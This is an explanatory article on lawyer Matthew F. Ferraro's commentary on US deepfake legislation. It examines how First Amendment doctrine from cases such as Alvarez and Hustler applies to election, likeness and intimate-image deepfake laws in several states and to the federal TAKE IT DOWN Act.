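# Matthew F. Ferraro on the First Amendment Limits of Deepfake Laws

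## Who is Matthew Ferraro, and what free-speech rules must a deepfake law meet?

Matthew F. Ferraro is an American lawyer who has written, spoken and advised clients about deepfakes since 2019. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording made or altered with artificial intelligence. Most American states now have laws against some kinds of deepfake, and many of these laws are aimed at elections. Because the laws restrict what people may publish, they must satisfy the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars government from abridging the freedom of speech.

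Ferraro's background is in national security. *Matthew F. Ferraro*, his profile at the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists posts at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence from 2006 to 2009, a year as a CIA intelligence officer, a Stanford law degree in 2013 and clerkships with three federal judges. He then practised at the firm WilmerHale. From 2023 to 2025 he was senior counselor for cybersecurity and emerging technology to the Secretary of Homeland Security, before joining Crowell & Moring as a partner. He also teaches the law of AI at George Mason University.

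His writing is mostly short and practical. The National Security Institute's *Matthew F. Ferraro In The News*, a running list from the George Mason institute where he is a senior fellow, consists of opinion pieces, trade articles, client alerts and press interviews, and a good share of them concern the damage that false media can do to companies. He first wrote about deepfake legislation in September 2019, in an article on Texas's new election law for the trade publication Law360. He followed it with WilmerHale's *Deepfake Legislation* (2019), a client alert surveying pending and adopted bills across the country. He has since contributed to two editions of the American Bar Association's cybersecurity handbook. The newer chapter, which Crowell & Moring's *Matthew F. Ferraro Authors Dealing with Deepfakes Chapter in ABA Cybersecurity Handbook* (2026) announced, is about the role of lawyers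 and law firms. In July 2026 he testified to a Senate committee about fraud against older people. Law firms write client alerts to tell companies what a statute requires, so a neutral summary of a bill in one of them is weak evidence that Ferraro thought the bill wise or constitutional.

### When the state can punish a lie

Suppose that ten days before an election for governor, someone posts a convincing but entirely false AI-made clip in which a candidate seems to admit taking a bribe. The state's election deepfake ban makes it a crime to distribute realistic fake video of a candidate in the last weeks of a campaign. Can the state convict the person who posted the clip?

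In *The Right to Lie with AI?*, Stewart and Littau review a decade of rulings on search engines, social media feeds and similar systems, and conclude that courts treat the output of algorithms as speech with at least some protection. The use of AI therefore does not settle whether a deepfake is protected. The Supreme Court also wrote in 1971 that the guarantee of free speech applies most fully and urgently to campaigns for office.

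A law also can't ban a clip just because it is a lie. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a newly elected member of a California water board, falsely introduced himself at a public meeting as a retired marine who had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005, which made false claims about military decorations a crime. Six justices voted to strike the Act down, but for two different sets of reasons, neither of which had five votes.

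Justice Kennedy wrote for four of the six. He said government may restrict speech because of its content only within a few categories that courts have long recognised, including defamation, fraud, incitement, true threats, obscenity, child pornography and speech integral to criminal conduct. False statements as such are not among them. The government had cited earlier opinions that called falsehoods worthless, but Kennedy answered that those opinions all dealt with lies that caused a legally recognised harm, such as injury to reputation or invasion of privacy. The Stolen Valor Act was different because it "targets falsity and nothing more." It covered a boast whispered at home as well as a public speech, and it required no proof that the liar had gained anything.

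Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, reached the same result using a more flexible test instead of a strict list of categories. His test, called intermediate scrutiny, weighs the harm a law does to speech against the importance of its goal, how far the law achieves that goal, and whether a less restrictive law would work. Breyer pointed out that most existing laws against lying require proof of injury or cover only settings where a lie is likely to do damage. He thought Congress could write a narrower medals law along those lines. He also worried that a government with broad power to prosecute falsehood could use it selectively against people it disliked.

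The two opinions apply different tests to the bribery clip. Under Kennedy's approach, a court would ask whether the clip falls into one of the old categories, and it may well be defamatory. A politician suing for defamation must prove actual malice, which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The person who fabricated the clip plainly knew, but a voter who reposted it in good faith did not and so has a defence. If the clip instead showed the candidate announcing support for an unpopular tax, it would be just as false and perhaps just as likely to move votes, but much harder to call defamatory. The election ban would still cover it. Under Breyer's approach, a court would consider how the legislature drew the ban. A law that applies only in the final days of a campaign, and only to fakes likely to cause a specific harm, has a better chance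 under Breyer's approach than under Kennedy's.

Three justices dissented in *Alvarez* and would have upheld the Act, reasoning that lies about one's own medals have no value and that punishing them deters no valuable speech. But the dissent is of limited help to a legislature writing a broad election law. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *When Are Lies Constitutionally Protected* counts five justices, the three dissenters plus Breyer and Kagan, who accepted that some knowing lies about matters such as history, religion or the social sciences are protected, at least in many contexts, because it is dangerous to let the state decide what is true. Much campaign argument concerns such matters. A fake recording is a somewhat easier case for the state, because people can often check whether a candidate spoke certain words.

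### Parody of public figures

If a comedian made the clip as a joke about the candidate's reputation for corruption, the starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). In November 1983 *Hustler* printed a mock liqueur advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister, appeared to describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The foot of the page carried a small-print notice not to take it seriously. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no one could reasonably have understood the advertisement as describing real events, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse the award.

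The Court held that a public figure cannot recover for the distress a parody causes unless the publication also contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Chief Justice Rehnquist rejected Falwell's argument that this parody was outrageous enough to be a special case, because "outrageousness" is too subjective and would let jurors impose liability according to their own tastes. The Court also refused to let a bad motive decide the matter, because the First Amendment protects many things that people say out of spite in debate about public affairs. This reasoning applies directly to any deepfake law that depends on an intent to injure a candidate, as the 2019 Texas law does, because most attack advertising and much satire are also intended to injure a candidate.

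*Hustler* protects deepfake satire less than it may seem to. The magazine won after a jury found that its parody was not believable, but a good deepfake is designed to be believed. If viewers take the comedian's clip for a real confession, the candidate can argue that it states a false fact and that the comedian knew it was false. The comedian will answer that the context, the exaggeration or a caption made the joke clear. *Hustler* does not settle who wins when only half the audience gets the joke, or when someone reposts the clip without the caption.

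### How courts test the statute

A court examines the law itself as well as the clip, and it can strike the law down even when the person challenging it has behaved badly.

A law that restricts speech because of its content generally has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must show a compelling interest and prove that the law is the least restrictive way to serve it. Kennedy's opinion in *Alvarez*, which used the phrase "exacting scrutiny", shows how demanding this is. He accepted that the honour of military medals mattered, but the government had no evidence that lies like Alvarez's had lowered the public's regard for them, and it could not explain why ordinary rebuttal would fail. It could also have published an online database of medal winners, which would have exposed liars without prosecuting anyone.

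For the bribery clip, the interest in an honest election is strong, and the argument will be about whether a ban is necessary or whether a label or the candidate's denial would be enough. Kennedy relied heavily on counterspeech, the idea that true speech is the remedy for false speech, but the line he quoted from Justice Brandeis recommends more speech only "if there be time". A candidate for governor probably has time to respond to a clip released ten days before the election, but may not if it is released ten hours before. The best argument for a ban limited to the eve of an election relies on that difference. Defenders of such bans can also cite *Hustler*, where the Court conceded that counterspeech cannot easily repair a damaged reputation.

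Evidence is a harder problem for the state. *Political Deepfakes and Elections*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of the First Amendment, cites fewer than 200 reported political deepfakes in 2024 and no criminal prosecutions. The first of these laws was also prompted by a video made without AI, a 2019 cheapfake that used ordinary editing to make Representative Nancy Pelosi appear drunk. A ban that covers only AI would not apply to that video, which could lead a judge to question whether the legislature was really trying to prevent the deception of voters.

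A law is overbroad if it reaches a substantial amount of protected speech compared with its lawful applications. A defendant can challenge a law on this ground even if the state could have punished the defendant's own conduct under a narrower law. The person who posted the bribery clip could therefore point to the law's effect on the comedian, or on a documentary maker who recreates a lost speech. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to computer-generated images in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). As MTSU describes the case, Congress had banned computer-made images that looked like minors in sexual situations. The Court struck down key parts of the ban because the justification for outlawing child pornography is that real children are exploited in making it. Stewart and Littau recount an older example from election law. In the 1970s, a federal court struck down as overbroad the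 parts of New York's Fair Campaign Code that forbade misrepresenting a candidate's qualifications, position or party affiliation.

Vagueness is a different defect from overbreadth, though challengers often plead the two together. A law is vague if people cannot tell what it forbids. Suppose a statute bans any video that is "deceptive" and "likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects". Someone about to post a clip has to guess how a jury will read those words, and cautious people will stay silent. The wording also gives prosecutors room to pick targets. A law can be clear and still overbroad, as a ban on all AI-made video of candidates, at any time and for any purpose, would be.

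The result also depends on the type of challenge. In an as-applied challenge, a speaker argues that the state cannot enforce the law against that speaker's own expression. In a facial challenge, the speaker asks the court to set the law aside for everyone because too many of its applications are unconstitutional. The comedian might win an as-applied case, but the state could still enforce the law against the maker of the bribery clip. Facial challenges are harder to win. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent two disputes over state social media laws back to the lower courts because they had not considered the full range of situations the laws covered.

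Many legislatures have tried to avoid these problems with a disclosure law, which permits synthetic media (any media that AI has generated or altered, harmful or not) as long as it carries a label. A label is less restrictive than a ban, but requiring one still regulates speech, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to stop them. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, which had in effect forced authors to name themselves. In *Citizens United* (2010), it upheld a rule that certain political advertisements must disclose who is responsible for them. Some compelled disclaimers therefore survive, depending on their details. A short line reading "made with AI" gives viewers of the bribery clip a useful fact, but the same words filling a phone screen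 would ruin the comedian's joke. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reports that some states, such as Colorado and Utah, ask for more than a short label, including details like who created the deepfake, when, and how they edited it. A duty to name the creator comes close to what the Court rejected in *McIntyre*. Stewart and Littau judge that mandatory disclaimers, like most of the common provisions in these laws, face significant First Amendment hurdles.

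### How many laws there are

California, Texas and Virginia passed the first state deepfake laws in 2019, according to *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025), which analysed 319 state bills from 2019 to 2024. Of the three, only California and Texas legislated on elections. State laws spread slowly at first and then very fast. In *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*, Ballotpedia counted 21 states with laws on political deepfakes in January 2025, 28 by that July, and still 28 on January 9, 2026. In more than half of those 28 states, the law applied only within a set number of days before an election.

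The number has risen since. In *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, Ryan (2026) counted 33 states that had enacted election deepfake laws by July 30, 2026, although those in Massachusetts and Hawaii were no longer in effect. The Massachusetts law had an expiry date and lapsed in February 2025 after less than three months. A week after Ryan's count, Axios used figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures to report 29 states with election deepfake laws in force. The counts differ mostly because Ryan included laws no longer in effect. Axios lists three states with outright bans. Minnesota and Texas forbid political deepfakes for a period before an election, and Maryland forbids them all year. The other states with laws in force require disclosure. Congress has set no national standard for election deepfakes, and courts have permanently blocked California's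 and Hawaii's laws on First Amendment grounds.

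## What did Ferraro say about satire and the breadth of deepfake laws?

On September 1, 2019, Texas became the first state to make election deepfakes a crime. Later that month, Ferraro gave an interview to Route Fifty, a news site about state and local government, for its article *States Try to Stop Political Deepfake Videos*. The reporter asks at the top of the article whether such bans are constitutional, but other people answer that question. Ferraro's quoted remarks are about enforcement, the speed of legislatures and the kind of bill likely to come next.

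Ferraro was doubtful about enforcement. He called it "a fair question how many people are going to be prosecuted" and thought legislators were probably "trying to make a statement that the behavior is wrong" while doing what they could to prevent it. A challenger could use this doubt to argue that such a law is unconstitutional, though Ferraro did not. Under Justice Breyer's test in *Alvarez*, a court asks how far a law achieves its goal, and a statute that mostly expresses disapproval would do badly on that question.

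He also thought legislators had "moved pretty quickly". He said film studios had faked footage of real people for decades, citing *Forrest Gump*, but many more people could now do it fast and with very little source video. He predicted, without recommending it, that future bills would deal with "not deepfake technology per se" but with particular uses of it, such as making pornography of someone without consent or disrupting elections. These two examples raise quite different First Amendment issues, because fake pornography injures an identifiable person, whereas a fake video about a candidate's tax policy may cause no legally recognised harm.

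### The Texas law of 2019

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) makes it a crime to create a deep fake video and cause it to be published or distributed within 30 days of an election, with the aim of harming a candidate or swaying the result. A deep fake video is one made "with the intent to deceive" that seems to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality". The crime is a Class A misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in county jail and a fine of up to $4,000. The bill passed the Senate with no votes against and the House by 141 to 3. The law does not apply to federal contests such as races for the US Senate, according to Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law*.

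Five days after the Texas law took effect, Ferraro (2019) wrote in Law360 that other states and Congress might adopt similar measures over the next year. According to WilmerHale's summary, the article, *Texas Law Could Signal More State, Federal Deepfake Bans*, led with Texas and then discussed Virginia, California and Congress.

Ferraro's opening sentence says that Texas prohibited the "creation or distribution" of deepfake videos. The statute is narrower because it joins the two acts with "and", so the same person must make the video and cause its release. Route Fifty made a similar mistake when it reported that a Texan who shared a video made elsewhere would be liable. On the plain wording, a voter who only reposts someone else's fake has not committed the offence, so the law does not apply to a large group of speakers.

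Others were more willing to predict how a court would rule. An opinion piece that same month, TribTalk's *Texas deepfake law unlikely to survive scrutiny of the courts* (2019), predicted that judges would strike the law down and called that a shame. The bill's sponsor was more hopeful, conceding in a statement printed in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2019) that the state probably could not ban the technology altogether, but arguing that it could pass a narrow limit to protect elections. Ferraro's interviews, his essay and the public summaries of his work from 2019 and early 2020 do not show him calling an election deepfake ban unconstitutional, vague or valid.

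His nationwide survey followed on September 25, 2019. Introducing it, WilmerHale wrote that lawmakers were responding to "what they see as" the rising dangers of deepfakes, attributing that judgment to the lawmakers. The IOGAN Act, a bill to fund research on detecting fakes, was too new for Ferraro to include. A House committee approved it the day the survey came out.

He discussed that bill in Nextgov's *Bill to Combat Deepfakes Passes House Committee* (2019), where he called the efforts in Congress and the states "strikingly bipartisan". Representative Jennifer Wexton had added an amendment directing the National Science Foundation to study how to help the public recognise fakes, and Ferraro described her emphasis on public awareness as "well-taken". Teaching people to spot fakes restricts nobody's speech, so his praise is little evidence of his view of bans. He spoke about pending and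 adopted laws on a panel in November, according to WilmerHale's *Fix Fake Symposium on Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2019), and again on an American Bar Association podcast in December, according to WilmerHale's *Interview on Disinformation and Deepfakes With National Security Law Today Podcast* (2019).

### The missing exception for satire

The clearest remark about satire from this period is in a July 2019 client alert from Ferraro's firm, WilmerHale. *Bipartisan Group of Legislators Unveils Bill to Address Threat of “Deepfake” Videos* describes the Deepfakes Report Act, which members of both parties had introduced in Congress on June 28. Ferraro's authorship is unconfirmed, and the National Security Institute's incomplete list of his writings does not include the alert, so it is safer to attribute the remark to the firm.

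The bill defined "digital content forgeries" as the use of emerging technologies, including AI, to fabricate or manipulate audio, visual or text content with the intent to mislead. WilmerHale thought this definition notable for including text, and noted that it had no exception for parody or satire. The firm attributed the concern about satire to civil liberties organisations, which had warned that attempts to regulate injurious videos could also cover satire. It did not say in the alert whether it agreed with them.

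The bill would have required the Department of Homeland Security to report on deepfake technology within 200 days of enactment and every 18 months after that, hold public hearings, and recommend any legal powers the government might need. According to WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law*, the Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent that October, by which time the first report was due within a year. Satirists had nothing to fear from the bill itself because it would not have banned anything, but its definition could have caused them trouble later if another legislature had copied it into a bill with penalties.

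Even then, the words "intent to mislead" would have protected much satire, because a comedian who expects the audience to get the joke does not intend to mislead anyone. An express exception also lets a lawyer say before publication that the clip is lawful, whereas a court may not decide the question of intent until trial.

Texas already had a criminal law with the same omission. The law, which the legislature passed in May 2019, has no exception for parody or for labeled videos. WilmerHale's December alert accurately describes the law's definition, time window and penalty but does not comment on either missing exception.

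### Cheapfakes and ordinary editing

Ferraro's most substantial point about the breadth of these laws concerned cheapfakes, which are made with ordinary editing rather than AI. He had not always distinguished them from deepfakes. His June 2019 CNN article, *6 Ways Businesses Can Battle Disinformation*, called the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi, which had spread online a few weeks earlier, a "rudimentary example" of the AI forgeries to come. By January 2020, he was treating ordinary editing as a separate problem that was harder to draft a law for.

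Ferraro commented on the state laws in an interview for Malwarebytes' *Deepfakes laws and proposals flood US* (2020), a security company's survey of about a dozen state and federal bills. The states had taken different approaches. Virginia had extended its revenge pornography law, Texas had legislated on elections, California had done both, and New York was considering rights over the digital likenesses of dead people. Ferraro welcomed this variety as an example of "the laboratories of democracy", saying, "This is what people cheer about." Justice Brandeis popularized the idea that one state can try out a policy while the others watch.

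Ferraro was praising experimentation in general, not defending any one statute. The First Amendment binds every state equally, so a state cannot excuse a restriction on protected speech by calling it an experiment, and Ferraro did not claim that it could. In the same interview, he identified a kind of experiment that he expected to go wrong.

The Pelosi cheapfake had prompted California's election law, but Ferraro said it would be "very hard" to draft a bill covering every cheapfake, because a broad definition could also catch regular video editing. Any of the many cuts in a broadcast interview may change viewers' impressions. A director who cuts from a candidate's speech to the faces in the audience can make the speech look like a success or a failure without intending any harm.

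A law limited to AI can define its target partly by the tool used, but a law that also covers cheapfakes has to define it by the effect, as footage that gives a false impression of what happened. A lot of honest editing fits that description, since news reports, documentaries and campaign advertisements all compress and rearrange events.

Ferraro was making an overbreadth argument, although he did not use the word. He described a law that would cover some deceptive videos that a state may well be able to punish, along with a large amount of protected speech. He did not weigh the two against each other, as a court would have to, or say that any existing statute had failed. His claim was about drafting, and a drafter could partly answer it by requiring proof that the editor intended to deceive. That requirement would protect the director who cut to the audience for variety. It would give less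 protection to someone making an attack advertisement, who chooses every cut to make an opponent look bad and whose opponent will call the result deceptive.

### Three clips under the Texas law

Texas is a good test of Ferraro's argument because its legislature took the approach he warned about. The Senate first passed a bill that covered only video made with AI. A House committee removed that limit, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, and the final law applies to video made by any method. The sponsor's statement, which is the best-known assurance that the law is narrow, still describes the crime as publishing a video made "using artificial intelligence", which is narrower than what passed. Ferraro did not apply his argument to Texas, and the three clips that follow are not his examples.

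The first example, the AI-made video of a candidate for governor admitting to a bribe, meets every element of the offense. Its maker intended to deceive viewers and injure the candidate, made the video, and released it ten days before the election, which is inside the window. The candidate never made the confession. The prosecution does not have to show that anyone believed the video or that it changed a vote. The same confession released as a sound recording would fall outside the law, because the statute covers only video. A video released 40 days before the vote would also fall outside it, at least until its maker took some further step to spread it inside the window.

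The second clip is an obvious parody, in which the candidate accepts a wheelbarrow of cash from a man dressed as a cartoon burglar. The comedian who made it wants the candidate to lose, so there is intent to injure. The statute has no exception for parody, so the comedian's main defence is that there was no intent to deceive. That defence should succeed for a clip this absurd. A more realistic parody is riskier, because a prosecutor can argue that the realism shows an intent to fool people. A caption reading "parody" would be useful evidence for the comedian, but the statute does not make it a complete defence. The risk to satire is real. The National Law Review reports that a Texas appeals court held a neighbouring subsection unconstitutional in 2023, partly because its wording could reach satire.

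The third clip is a real speech, slowed down so that the candidate sounds drunk. It would clearly have been legal under the Senate's first version, because nobody used AI to make it. Under the final law, its legality depends on what counts as an action that did not occur. The defence will say that the candidate gave this speech, in these words, and that only the speed is false. The prosecution will say that the video shows her slurring, which she did not do. Both readings are reasonable, and someone deciding whether to post the clip can't know which one a court will adopt. That uncertainty is a problem of vagueness as well as a question of breadth, though Ferraro raised only breadth.

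The prosecution's reading, if right, would be hard to limit to slowed-down speeches. An advertisement that cuts from a candidate's best line to a bored audience filmed an hour earlier also shows something that did not happen, since the audience was not bored by that line. Only the editor's intent would then separate a crime from a normal campaign advertisement.

A dispute of roughly this kind arose within months of the law taking effect. Malwarebytes reports that Houston's mayor, Sylvester Turner, asked the district attorney to investigate an opponent's campaign over a television advertisement that contained edited photographs of him and an allegedly fake text message. Such a request from an incumbent, over an ordinary attack advertisement, could start the kind of selective prosecution that Justice Breyer feared in *Alvarez*.

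### Rules that fall short of laws

Ferraro came closest to stating his own preference in *Through A Straw Darkly* (Ferraro, 2020), an April 2020 essay about a conference at New York University. Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union had said there that concentrating on deepfakes was "like looking through a straw", because simple deceptions such as forged fliers also do damage. Ferraro agreed that the public's focus was too narrow, and the flood of false remedies and rumours in the early weeks of the coronavirus pandemic had strengthened his view.

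This is slightly at odds with what he had told Malwarebytes in January. If deepfakes are only a small part of the problem, a law confined to them will miss most of it, yet he had just explained why a wider law would be hard to write. His essay offers a way around this difficulty, which is to rely less on new statutes. He believed measures "which fall short of actual laws", such as the House of Representatives' ethics guidelines against spreading deepfakes, could discourage malicious use. He saw a "huge delta" between doing nothing and passing a new law, with room for ethical guidelines, professional rules, administrative regulations, informal guidance and social norms.

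He did not defend this preference on First Amendment grounds. He mentioned that one panel had explored the tension between "unfettered speech and wise restraints", but did not say how he would resolve it. Some measures on his list, such as social norms, avoid the constitutional problem because they involve no government action. Administrative regulations still raise it, because the First Amendment applies to them as much as to statutes. The House guidelines carry less constitutional risk than a general ban because they govern only the chamber's members and staff, but for the same reason they would do nothing about an anonymous stranger who posts a fake confession ten days before an election.

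## Which kinds of deepfake law did Ferraro present as leaving room for protected speech?

A candidate who finds out who posted such a clip can sue, and Ferraro had written about lawsuits of this kind a month before his essay. In *Identifying the Legal and Business Risks of Disinformation and Deepfakes*, WilmerHale lawyers Ferraro, Chipman and Preston (2020) advised companies on false media ranging from impersonation scams to invented product scandals. They discussed free speech very briefly, writing that "free speech rights protect opinion" but that victims may still have legal recourse, particularly when someone defames a private individual or profits from spreading lies.

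Most of the remedies they listed are old and have nothing to do with AI, such as claims for defamation, misuse of a person's likeness, deliberate infliction of emotional distress and unfair trade practices. A company whose logo appears in a forgery that confuses customers may also have a claim under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. Fraud is not on the list, but the paper covers it at length as a business risk. In one reported case from 2019, the head of a British energy firm wired $243,000 to a supplier in Hungary because he thought the voice on the phone was his boss's.

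Ferraro and his colleagues wanted victims to use these remedies, since the last of their seven recommendations to businesses is to go to court if necessary. But that advice about existing law does not settle which new laws the Constitution allows. The answer depends on more than the protection for opinion, because *Alvarez* also protects some false statements of fact. A politician who sued over a deepfake for emotional distress would have to satisfy *Hustler*, a case the paper does not mention.

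### California's AB 730

The paper also covered two new California laws, one on sexual deepfakes and one, AB 730, on election deepfakes. AB 730 let a candidate sue anyone who distributed certain deepfakes "with actual malice" and without a warning label. Ferraro and Tompros (2021), in *New York's Right to Publicity and Deepfakes Law Breaks New Ground*, added that the law applied within 60 days of an election, to fakes intended to injure a candidate's reputation or deceive voters.

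As described, California's law would let the candidate in the bribery clip sue its maker, unless the clip carried a warning label. A voter who reposted the clip in good faith would not be liable, but a campaign consultant who passed it on knowing it was fake could be. Under the Texas law, the consultant could be liable only if he had also made the video. But California's law exposed people only to lawsuits, not to jail.

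The actual malice requirement does little to protect satirists, who know their clips are fake and so need a label or an express exception. *Before the Truth Puts on Its Shoes* (2025) recounts that a federal judge later blocked a broader California ban, passed in 2024, because it lacked free-speech protection for parody and satire.

Ferraro reported AB 730 without endorsing it. He and his colleagues told readers only that the California laws might apply, depending on the circumstances.

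### New York's law of 2020

Ferraro explained most fully how a deepfake statute can make room for speech in his 2021 article on New York's deepfake law, written with Louis Tompros, a litigator in WilmerHale's Boston office. The state legislature passed the law unanimously, and Governor Andrew Cuomo signed it in late 2020. One part protects the likenesses of dead people, and the other lets people sue over sexual deepfakes.

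The part on the dead extends the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their name, voice and image, for 40 years after death. During that time, anyone who wants to use a commercially valuable likeness to sell things needs consent from the heirs or other rights holders. A separate rule covers digital replicas, meaning realistic computer-generated performances that the person never gave. It applies only to people who worked as actors, singers, dancers or musicians. Ferraro and Tompros called the law "path-breaking" because no other state had explicitly extended the right of publicity to computer-generated likenesses, but that is not a judgment about whether the law is constitutional.

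Both rights have broad exceptions for parody, criticism, and work of educational or news value. Heirs can still win, however, if a dead person's likeness is so closely tied to a product that it amounts to advertising. Ferraro and Tompros described the exceptions as acknowledging what the governor's office called "longstanding First Amendment protections", but did not say whether the Constitution required the exceptions or whether the exceptions went far enough.

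The replica rule also had a safe harbour for anyone who used a conspicuous disclaimer. Suppose a well-known singer lived in New York until her death, and a producer then makes, without asking her heirs, a film in which her digital replica plays a fictional detective.

If the film has no disclaimer, the heirs have a good case under the 2020 law. The singer was a professional performer, the replica is realistic, and she appears as a fictional character in a scripted film. The remaining question is whether the public is likely to think the heirs approved, and many viewers would. The heirs could recover the greater of their losses or $2,000, plus the producer's profits from the replica and possibly punitive damages.

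*An Act to amend the civil rights law* (New York State Senate, 2025) reprints the old text, which treated a replica with a disclaimer as unlikely to deceive the public, so a film producer who included one would win. The disclaimer had to appear in the credits and in any related advertisement that showed the replica, so putting it at the end of the film was not enough if the trailer showed the replica without one. The rule also covered live musical performances, but a concert has no credits, and the text does not specify where a promoter should put the disclaimer.

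Parodies, documentaries and biographical dramas needed no disclaimer. Neither did a film that showed the singer as herself, however fictional the plot. The rule targeted producers who cast a dead performer in a new role.

A label does not protect the maker of a sexual deepfake from a lawsuit. Suppose someone publishes a realistic sexual video of a living singer, with a caption on every frame saying that it is fake and that she took no part. She can still sue, but she has to show that the publisher knew, or reasonably should have known, that she did not consent. The caption is close to an admission of this. Consent counts only if she signed a written agreement in plain language, according to the New York State Senate's *Private right of action for unlawful dissemination or publication*.

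The exceptions for sexual material are narrower too. They cover reporting on unlawful activity, legal proceedings, matters of legitimate public concern, work of political or news value, and commentary that the state or federal constitution protects. The singer's fame does not by itself make the video newsworthy. The exception for constitutionally protected commentary gives a publisher little certainty, because a court would still have to decide whether the constitution protects the video.

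Ferraro and Tompros noted that the two rules treat disclaimers differently but did not explain why. The rules probably differ because they address different harms. The replica rule was meant to stop the public from wrongly thinking the heirs had approved the replica, which a clear notice can do. A sexual deepfake humiliates the person it shows and invades her privacy even if every viewer knows it is fake. Invasion of privacy is one of the legally recognised harms named in *Alvarez*, so a state can defend the sexual deepfake rule without claiming a general power over false speech.

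New York has since removed the safe harbour that Ferraro described. An amendment effective December 11, 2025 dropped the disclaimer rule and the requirement that the replica be likely to deceive the public, as MSK's *New York State Legislature’s Preliminary Response to AI* (2025) explains. It also extended the replica rule to sound recordings and to audiovisual works generally. The heirs must now show that the producer knew the replica was unauthorised. A disclaimer stating that it was unauthorised would once have protected the producer of the detective film, but would now help the heirs prove their case.

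Parody, satire, criticism and news are still exempt. But the replica rule now applies to replicas that deceive nobody, so the state can no longer defend it as a measure against deception and has to rely on the heirs' property right in the performer's likeness.

### Washington and Pennsylvania

Ferraro joined Crowell & Moring in June 2025. That August, the firm published *Forged Faces, Real Liability*, an alert on two new state laws. His authorship is unconfirmed, so the views in the alert are best treated as the firm's.

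The Pennsylvania and Washington laws both create crimes that require a harmful purpose. Pennsylvania's covers people who make or spread deepfakes with intent to defraud or injure, and the penalty can reach seven years in prison if the aim is fraud, coercion or theft. Washington's covers using a "forged digital likeness" to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate someone, or for any other unlawful purpose, and carries up to 364 days in jail. In both states, it can be enough that the defendant should have known the likeness was fake. That is easier to prove than the actual malice AB 730 requires, but prosecutors must also prove the harmful purpose.

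Pennsylvania's law exempts satire and content in the public interest, and allows a disclaimer that the likeness is fake as a defence. Washington's exempts matters of political, religious, historical, educational or public interest, among others. Crowell & Moring described Washington's exemptions, including one for platforms that respond promptly to takedown requests, as "attempting to balance enforcement with First Amendment protections", a phrase that leaves open whether they succeed.

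Whether the bribery clip is exempt depends on the wording of each state's law. A label would protect its maker in Pennsylvania. In Washington, the maker could argue that even an unlabelled clip is exempt because a confession by a candidate for governor concerns a political matter. A prosecutor would reply that a forged confession is not a matter of political interest merely because it shows a politician. If the maker is right, the law covers few election deepfakes. A separate Washington law on election deepfakes, passed in 2023, requires political advertisements to disclose manipulated content, according to BakerHostetler's *Washington State Broadly Criminalizes All Malicious Deepfakes*.

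Washington went further in 2026 by expanding its personality rights law to cover AI-generated likenesses, effective June 11, according to Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026). In *Washington State Enacts Broad Deepfake Personality Rights Law*, Frankfurt Kurnit predicts a First Amendment challenge because the law creates liability for non-commercial and expressive uses. The firm says the statute leaves unclear whether a documentary maker could be liable for recreating an event with AI, or whether a clear disclaimer would help.

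### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Ferraro describes the main federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, in the Crowell & Moring alert *Federal and State Regulators Target AI Chatbots and Intimate Imagery* (2025). His later Senate testimony lists him as the alert's first author. The Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI forgeries intended to cause harm. It also requires websites and apps to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty, which began on May 19, 2026.

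These two parts of the Act raise different speech problems. The criminal part resembles New York's rule on sexual deepfakes because it punishes an injury to an identifiable person. The removal part makes platforms act before any court has decided whether an image is unlawful. A platform that has 48 hours to respond and is being watched by a regulator has good reason to delete an image before checking the complaint, even if the complaint is false and the image is a lawful news photograph. ZwillGen's *Unpacking The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s Compliance Ambiguities* reports that the FTC sent warning letters to major technology companies in May 2026. Speech and privacy advocates have criticised the removal provisions for failing to guard against abusive requests, according to Perkins Coie's *Another Take on the TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

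The New York law avoided this problem because it left Section 230 intact, the federal statute that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. Ferraro noted this in 2021. In the 2025 alert, he and his colleagues warned platforms of "significant compliance burdens" and told them to prepare their removal procedures, but did not discuss the First Amendment.

The alert also covers cases that prosecutors brought under older laws. In August 2024, San Francisco sued more than a dozen of the most-visited websites that make sexual deepfakes under state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography. Several of the sites went offline or settled.

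### Advice to the Senate

Ferraro testified in a personal capacity to the Senate Special Committee on Aging in July 2026. In *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*, Ferraro (2026) recommended measures that do not require a ban on speech: more public education, better coordination between federal and state agencies, and wider use of technology that detects fakes or records where media came from.

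He suggested educating older adults through people they already trust, such as doctors, pharmacists and staff at senior centres. He also described technology such as provenance tools, which attach data to a file showing whether AI generated it or a person captured it. He wanted more people to adopt these tools but did not call for a law requiring them. Unlike voluntary adoption, such a law could raise the same compelled-speech questions as disclosure laws.

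He also acknowledged that synthetic media can be valuable for artistic expression, education and accessibility, and said that responses to fraud should not reduce the appetite for innovation and creativity. He did not base a constitutional argument on this. His definition of a deepfake covered only realistic media used maliciously as disinformation, so it excluded legitimate art.

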